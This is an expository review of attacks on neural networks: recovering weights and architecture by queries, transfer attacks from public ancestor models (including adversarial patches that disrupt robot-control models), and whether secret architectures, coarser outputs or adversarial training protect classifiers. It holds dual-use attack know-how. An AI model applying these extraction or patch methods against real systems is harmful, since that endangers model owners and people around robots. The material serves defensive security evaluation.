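Take a unit with two inputs and weights 3 and −1, and let $g = 2$. A step of 0.1 in the first input gives 0.6, and the same step in the second gives 0.2, so the first weight is three times as large as the second in magnitude. A step of 0.1 in both inputs gives 0.4. Weights with the same sign would give 0.8, so these have opposite signs. The attacker now knows the weights up to a common factor, and needs a separate calculation to find that factor's sign. Once the attacker has the first layer's weights, they can account for that layer's effect and treat the second layer in the same way.

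A 1994 proof showed that, in principle, the outputs of a network with sigmoid units, which have a smooth activation function, determine both its architecture and its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the units. The proof relies on knowing the output at every possible input, but an attacker can make only a finite number of queries, and many sets of weights can fit those.

Practical methods for recovering a network's weights have nearly always assumed a known architecture. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Navigating the Deep*. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each, whereas earlier methods had struggled to get past the third layer.

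*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) removed the assumption that the attacker already knows a convolutional network's architecture. Its method uses the fact that each recovered set of weights has one number per pixel and can be laid out as an image. A convolutional unit is connected to only a small patch of the input, so the numbers outside that patch are zero.

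| Pattern in the recovered weights | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Non-zero numbers across the whole image | The layer is fully connected |
| Non-zero numbers only in a 5-by-5 block | The filters are 5 by 5 |
| Blocks start at least 2 pixels apart | The stride is 2 |
| Some blocks are cut off at the image's edge | The layer pads its input with zeros |
| The blocks contain three different sets of weights | There are three output channels |
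| Two shifted copies of a block, one subtracted from the other | The layer uses max-pooling |

The last pattern arises because max-pooling adds kinks. When two positions in the same pooling window tie for the largest value, a small change decides which one the network passes on, so the kink depends on the difference between their weights. If the filter's stride is $s$ and the copies are at most $d$ pixels apart in either direction, the window is $d/s + 1$ positions wide. With a stride of 1 and copies up to 2 pixels apart, the window is 3 by 3. Average pooling produces no such ties, but it makes the weights recovered for the next layer repeat in equal blocks.

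Kinks in deeper layers produce larger patterns made of several patches, which the attacker has to filter out. The attacker first needs the weights of the earlier layers to study a deeper layer properly. The method therefore reveals the whole architecture only if it also recovers most of the weights, and an attacker who has both no longer needs a surrogate.

The attack works only if the attacker can send any numbers as input, not just valid images, and the network calculates with 64-bit precision and uses only ReLU as its activation function. The attacker can work from raw scores or from labels alone. With labels alone, the attacker looks for kinks at the boundary between two classes.

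Liu, Ma and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, but the networks were small. The designs taken from earlier work had two convolutional layers followed by one or two fully connected layers. A third design, a digit classifier, had three convolutional layers with different filter sizes, strides, padding and pooling, and at most three output channels per layer. For one of the networks with two convolutional layers, recovering the whole network took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. Recovering the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds.

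*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can find the number of units in each layer of a fully connected network by guessing. The attacker tries one unit, then two, and so on, and calculates the next layer's weights each time. If a layer has ten units and the attacker guesses 13, each set of weights in the next layer ends in three zeros, because the three extra units don't exist. The largest network in the paper's main results had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 55,000 weights. Recovering it took 8 to 14 million queries and 44 minutes to two and a half hours.

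ResNet-18 has about 200 times as many weights and also has skip connections. Neither method covers skip connections or recurrent layers, so for now exact reconstruction is a threat mainly to small, simple networks.

### From a public ancestor

Many developers start from a public checkpoint, a trained model whose weights anyone can download, and fine-tune it for their own task. An attacker who knows which checkpoint a developer used has the architecture and an approximation of the weights. This was enough to disrupt private versions of Whisper, the speech recogniser, without querying them.

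*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea on models that control robots. These models take a camera image and a written instruction and output the robot's next movement. One of the targets, OpenVLA, is a fine-tuned version of Prismatic-7B, a public model that answers questions about images.

The attacker placed a patch covering 5% of the camera image at a random position. Pang and colleagues optimised the patch on a public model, without using OpenVLA. The patch disturbed the model's internal representation of each part of the image and weakened the evidence for the objects, attributes and positions mentioned in the instruction. The table shows how often OpenVLA completed simulated tasks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

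| Patch | What the surrogate shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.8% |
| Random noise | – | 49.0% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | Neither the language model nor the full image encoder | 48.7% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5-7B | The language model | 43.8% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | Both, as its direct ancestor | 33.2% |

Even a patch of random noise lowered the completion rate by 20 points. The direct ancestor's patch lowered it by 16 points more than noise did, the partly related model's by 5 points more, and the least related model's by about the same amount as noise.

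The weakening fits the idea that relatedness matters, but PaliGemma may also be a poor surrogate. Patches made on it had little effect even on its own descendant, a robot-control model called π0.5. That model completed 94.6% of tasks with a random patch and 92.2% with the most effective patch that Pang and colleagues' methods produced on PaliGemma. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed π0.5 too much for the patches to transfer, and that refining each movement over several steps smooths out the disturbance. They did not test the two explanations separately.

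The experiment also can't separate the value of the architecture from that of the weights, because Prismatic shares both with OpenVLA.

A patch made on one model can work against several of its descendants. UniVLA, another descendant of Prismatic, completed 93.1% of tasks without a patch, 67.6% with random noise and 46.0% with the patch made on Prismatic. Patches optimised on a separate collection of real robot images worked about as well as those optimised on images from the simulated tasks, so the attacker did not need images of the target's tasks either. All the task results come from simulation, so they don't show how well a printed patch would work on a physical robot.

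The attacker still has to know which public model the target was fine-tuned from. If the developer hasn't named it, the target's outputs might help identify it, since Kalin and colleagues could recognise particular public models from their outputs. However, fine-tuning changes those outputs, and Kalin and colleagues don't report how accurately they could identify a fine-tuned model's architecture.

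## Does hiding the architecture protect a model?

Hiding the architecture does little to protect an undefended image classifier from an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Hiding it can make a targeted attack much harder, but mainly because the attacker usually lacks the weights too. If the developer trained the classifier to resist attacks, knowing about that training helps an attacker more than knowing the layers.

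### The cases for and against secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks harder. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture has to discover it, rely on surrogates that may match it poorly, or send queries. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2023), in *Sequential Architecture-Agnostic Black-Box Attack Design and Analysis*, give three reasons to avoid queries: the provider may limit them, they may cost money, and each one raises the risk of detection. The difficulty of querying depends on the setting. Suya and colleagues point out that a malware writer may be unable to query the victim's detector at all. But an attacker can send unlimited queries to a model running on their own hardware, even if a secure enclave hides its weights.

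In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The design is hard to keep secret, because many people have to work with it, and hard to replace once it leaks. The key is short, and its owner can change it at any time. The case against relying on a secret network architecture starts from this rule, treating the architecture as the cipher's design and the weights as the key.

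Secret weights protect a network less well than a secret key protects a cipher. With a good cipher, an enemy who learns one key learns nothing about the next, but an adversarial example made on one network often fools another with different weights. Many old adversarial examples may therefore still work after a company retrains its network. Keeping the weights secret is not enough either, and much of the protection has to come from what the network has learned.

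### Success rates without the architecture

Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey of untargeted attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers seems to show that secrecy is useless. The table compares average error rates with and without access to the target's weights.

| What the attacker used | Errors caused |
|---|---|
| The target's labels | 99.5% |
| The target's scores | 98.5% |
| Possible architectures, training data and training procedure (four attacks) | 19%, 72%, 80%, 93% |
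| The target's weights (four attacks) | 97%, 98%, 99%, 100% |

(Their summary gives 95.6% for one of the attacks in the last row, but their detailed results give 98.6%.)

This is not a controlled comparison, because the attacks had different limits and different targets. The label-only attack limited the Euclidean length of the change, and the score-only attack limited the number of altered pixels. Among the transfer attacks, the one that reached 93% could change every pixel by up to 10/256, the one that reached 19% could change every pixel by up to 8/256, and the one that reached 80% could change 1,024 pixels completely. The label-only and score-only figures each come from two networks, and the 19% comes from one. All the rates also include mistakes the networks would make without an attack.

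Comparing the same attack with and without the target's weights removes some of these differences. LGV, which trains a surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects many versions of it, caused a 97% error rate on a ResNet-50 when the attacker had the weights. Without the target's weights, it caused error rates of 90% on ResNet-152, 82% on VGG-19 and 45% on Inception-v3, which misclassifies 24% of unaltered images. Lacking the weights may therefore weaken the attack only slightly against one network but remove most of its effect against another.

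A transfer attack on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers produced a higher average error rate than white-box attacks did, 47.5% compared with about 42%, but most of its targets had weaker defences. Four of the five had trained on adversarial examples made for other networks, which is a weaker defence than training on examples made for the network itself. The fifth used Mądry and colleagues' stronger method, and the attack raised its error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. The white-box attacks raised the error rate of networks with stronger defences from 12.5% to 42%.

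A developer may gain more from hiding the training data than from hiding a standard architecture. In one transfer attack, the attacker had neither CIFAR-10's training data nor similar images and caused an error rate of 47%. In another, the attacker had the training data and caused an error rate of 93%. The two attacks also used different methods and targets, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude that access to the training data seems critical for transfer.

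### What the queries cost

Fenaux and Kerschbaum do not report how many queries the label-only and score-only attacks needed. Mumcu and Yilmaz report query counts for the harder task of making Inception-v3 output a chosen label.

| What the attacker receives | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All the scores | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| The top score | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| The label | 2.7 million | 90% |
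| The label, with Inception-v3 among five public candidates | 56 | 98.4% |

The first three rows show how many queries NES needs per image. NES is an older attack that estimates the gradient from the target's outputs for randomly altered images. In the last row, the attacker makes the 56 queries only once, to identify the model.

To identify it, the attacker downloads several public classifiers, makes adversarial examples on each, and sends a few from each to the target. Let $q_i$ be the share of the examples from classifier $i$ that fool the target. For every pair of classifiers, the attacker keeps a running total and adds

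$$\log \frac{q_i}{q_j}$$

after each batch, stopping when any total passes a threshold in either direction. Suppose a batch contains five examples from each of two classifiers, and the target misclassifies all five from one and two from the other. The batch adds $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, so if later batches go the same way, the total passes a threshold of 8 after nine batches, or 90 queries.

Identifying the public model makes the attack white-box, which explains the large saving. A developer who deploys a public model unchanged gains little by hiding its name. When the target is not among the candidates, the method almost always fails for targeted attacks. Adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 or a vision transformer produced the attacker's chosen label on the other two less than 0.3% of the time.

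For untargeted attacks, finding the closest architecture hardly mattered. With four candidate architectures, Mumcu and Yilmaz's method caused an average error rate of 91% on ten public classifiers after about 306 queries. Four of those classifiers were the candidates themselves, and the average on the other six was 87.5%. Examples made on a single vision transformer, DeiT-S, caused an error rate of 87.1% on the same six without any queries.

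### A small filter that works on several networks

Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, describe an attack that needs neither queries nor the target's gradient once the attacker has prepared it. The attacker convolves the image with a small filter $k$ and adds the result to the image:

$$x' = x + x * k.$$

A filter with a 3-by-3 grid for each of the three colour channels has only 27 numbers. Warnecke and Rieck used the gradients of one network to choose these numbers, then applied the same filter to every image. Their introduction gives success rates of 45% to 94% for 3-by-3 filters, but their abstract gives 30% to 80%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

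The filters worked well on networks they had not been made for. Warnecke and Rieck tested VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 at two strengths and compared each transferred filter with the one made for the target network. The transferred filters were 69% to 102% as successful at the higher strength and 50% to 102% as successful at the lower strength, where the ResNet-50 filter produced the two worst results. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that a filter contains so few numbers that it can hardly encode the details of one network.

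After scaling, one of the ResNet filters has −1 in the centre, about 0.8 beside it and about −0.53 in the corners. The values add up to almost zero, so the filter barely changes a uniform area such as a clear sky. It changes a fine checkerboard pattern about 60 times as strongly. The attack thus mainly disturbs edges and fine texture, which all three networks probably use.

The perturbations are large, however. The root-mean-square change is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps at the lower strength and about 25 at the higher, while most of the attacks discussed earlier could not change any pixel by more than 16. The results show that an attacker may not need to know which convolutional network they face. But all three targets were undefended convolutional networks, so the results do not show that the filters would fool a transformer or a defended network.

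### When training matters more than architecture

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested transfer and query attacks on ImageNet classifiers with and without adversarial training, mostly with a perturbation budget of 4/255. LGV, a transfer attack, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 87.4% of the time and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 only 2.2% of the time. Those targets also differ in depth, but in a separate comparison of two ResNet-50s, the success rate was 90.1% without adversarial training and between 1% and 3% with it.

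An attacker can recover part of this loss by using an adversarially trained surrogate, as in Awad and colleagues' tests. The table shows success rates for the momentum attack with two versions of the same wide, 101-layer ResNet as the surrogate. The last column gives the rates for AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when the attacker had the target's weights.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate | AutoAttack |
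|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 51.6% | 16.0% | – |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.0% | 12.4% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarially trained | 0.6% | 9.7% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L, adversarially trained | 0.5% | 8.9% | 26.0% |

The adversarially trained surrogate achieved 37% of AutoAttack's success rate against ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network, and 34% against Swin-L, a transformer. It achieved only 25% against ResNet-18, even though the surrogate is also a ResNet. Matching the target's training therefore helped much more than matching its architecture family. Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of adversarially trained networks aligned better with one another than with those of ordinary networks, even when the adversarially trained networks had very different architectures.

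LGV gained little from an adversarially trained surrogate, for a reason that supports this explanation. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which destroyed its robustness, so a white-box attack fooled every version of the surrogate. Another attack, which only changed the surrogate's skip connections at random, did gain from an adversarially trained surrogate. The surrogate remained about 52% accurate under white-box attack after those changes.

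Defended systems may therefore form their own families. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that breaking one public defence can expose private systems that use the same kind of defence. They counted only images that every system classified correctly before the attack, and used the same budget of 4/255 in their main tests.

They found that adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. Using the same architecture gave an attacker almost no help when the training differed, as in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

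The results were similar for systems that answer questions about images. They all used the same architecture to process the image and differed only in how that part was trained. Adversarial examples made against a version with ordinary training succeeded at most 0.6% of the time against the adversarially trained versions. Examples made against one of three adversarially trained versions succeeded against the others 6% to 12% of the time, close to the white-box rates of 13% to 14%.

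Wang and colleagues' claim about families is weaker for classifiers with different architectures. Among four adversarially trained classifiers, examples transferred only 5.8% of the time on average, or about 18% of the white-box rate. The highest rate, 13.6%, was from one transformer to another. Architecture may therefore still matter, but the same researchers trained both transformers, so a shared training method could also explain the higher rate.

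The evidence is stronger for purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues tested eight, from simple blurring to diffusion models. An attack that ignored the purifier succeeded 16% of the time on average. An attack computed through one lightweight diffusion purifier succeeded 79% of the time against the eight others. (Their published averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier without a purifier.) But the attacker had the weights of the classifier, which was the same in every system. The rates would probably be lower with a private classifier.

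One disagreement remains about undefended targets. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates worked much worse than ordinary ones against an ordinary target, while Awad and colleagues had found that they worked better. The perturbation budget may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues used an adversarially trained transformer to make examples that fooled four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, with a budget of 16/255, four times Djilani and colleagues' usual budget.

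### Mixing architectures

A defender could combine different architectures so that an attack on one fails on another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, white-box attacks on adversarially trained ResNet-50 and Swin-B networks each succeeded about 32% of the time. Examples made on the ResNet fooled the Swin 3.6% of the time, and examples made on the Swin fooled the ResNet 7.0% of the time. If the defender chose between the two networks at random for each image, these rates imply that an attacker who targeted only one would succeed roughly 18% to 20% of the time.

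An attacker who knew both networks could do better by averaging their gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with other randomised defences. Alternating between networks can also make a system easier to attack than its most robust network alone. White-box attacks on the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B succeeded 14.2% of the time. If the defender alternated it with the more fragile ViT-B, an attack designed only for ViT-B would succeed against the system about 22% of the time.

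Djilani and colleagues tested a mixture of an ordinary ConvNeXt and an adversarially trained Swin-L. AutoAttack succeeded on it 25.5% of the time, the lowest rate among nine defended models. But when the attacker used ordinary surrogates, the best transfer-based attack fooled the mixture 4.8% of the time and a similarly trained Swin-L alone 1.3% of the time. They suspect that the ordinary network in the mixture resembled the surrogates. With adversarially trained surrogates, the attack did about equally well on both, fooling the mixture 11.8% of the time and the Swin-L 12.6%. Adding a different architecture gave little extra protection against either kind of surrogate.

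The benefit also depends on which surrogate the attacker picks. In Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests, VGG-16 misclassified 90% of the examples made on Inception-v3, while the transformer ViT-B misclassified only 28%. For examples made on the transformer DeiT-S, the error rates were 91% on VGG-16 and 57% on ViT-B. Adding a transformer to a convolutional network would therefore help more against an attacker with a convolutional surrogate than against one with a transformer surrogate.

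Wang and colleagues want developers to aim for defences with different weaknesses, for example by training networks so that their gradients do not align, but they do not test such a defence. Different layer types alone do not guarantee different weaknesses. One attack defeated most of the purifiers, even though blurring, image compression and diffusion models work very differently.

### Coarser outputs and adversarial training

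A provider can also return less information. NES needed more than 200 times as many queries with only labels as with all the scores, but later attacks have narrowed that gap. Suya and colleagues compared two targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries. One used the top score, and the other, SignFlip, used only the label. SignFlip did better at most query counts, probably because researchers have developed few attacks for models that return only the top scores.

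Coarser outputs seem to protect a model more when the attacker has few queries. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, with 1,000 queries per image, the score-based attack Square fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 79% of the time, while SignFlip, which uses only labels, stayed below about 40%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square succeeded 16% of the time and SignFlip 4%. The attacks also differ in method, so the type of output may not explain the whole gap. Returning only labels also makes the architecture harder to infer, but it does nothing against a transferred example or a prepared filter.

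Adversarial training is the only one of these defences that clearly helps even when the attacker knows everything. Attackers with the weights fooled ordinary networks almost every time, but AutoAttack fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 44% of the time and Swin-L 26% of the time. Hiding the weights lowered the best attack's success rate further, to 16% on the ResNet-50 and about 13% on Swin-L.

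That protection shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255, an attack that combined surrogates with several thousand queries fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 33% of the time. Djilani and colleagues also warn that each published defended network gives attackers a better surrogate for other defended networks.

### Why evaluations should grant full knowledge

An evaluation that withholds information from the attacker can overstate a model's security. DiffPure, a diffusion-based purifier, let through only 6% of adversarial examples when the attack ignored the purification, but 64% when the attack accounted for it, even though the attacker used a different purifier as the surrogate.

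Attackers also have several ways to find out an architecture, and a developer can't measure how long it will stay secret. Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the model gives the evaluator a fixed standard that doesn't depend on guessing how long the secret will last. A defence that withstands every possible attack with full knowledge also withstands attackers who know less, because an attacker can always ignore information.

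Evaluators can run only the attacks they know, and a white-box attack may fail for reasons such as a blocked gradient, so they should test transfer and query attacks as well. Djilani and colleagues found that networks with better white-box results usually did better against these attacks too, but their mixture of ConvNeXt and Swin-L, which ranked first of the nine networks in the white-box test, was an exception.

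Developers can also test attacks that use less knowledge of the model to measure how many queries and how much money and time secrecy adds to an attack. These tests need to give the attacks a fair chance. Suya and colleagues found that some new attacks had looked better than older ones only because the older ones had received less information, and that some transfer attacks succeed much more often when every attack gets the same running time instead of the same number of steps. If the target is defended, the attacker should also get surrogates with a similar defence, which alone raised the momentum attack's success against Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.9%.
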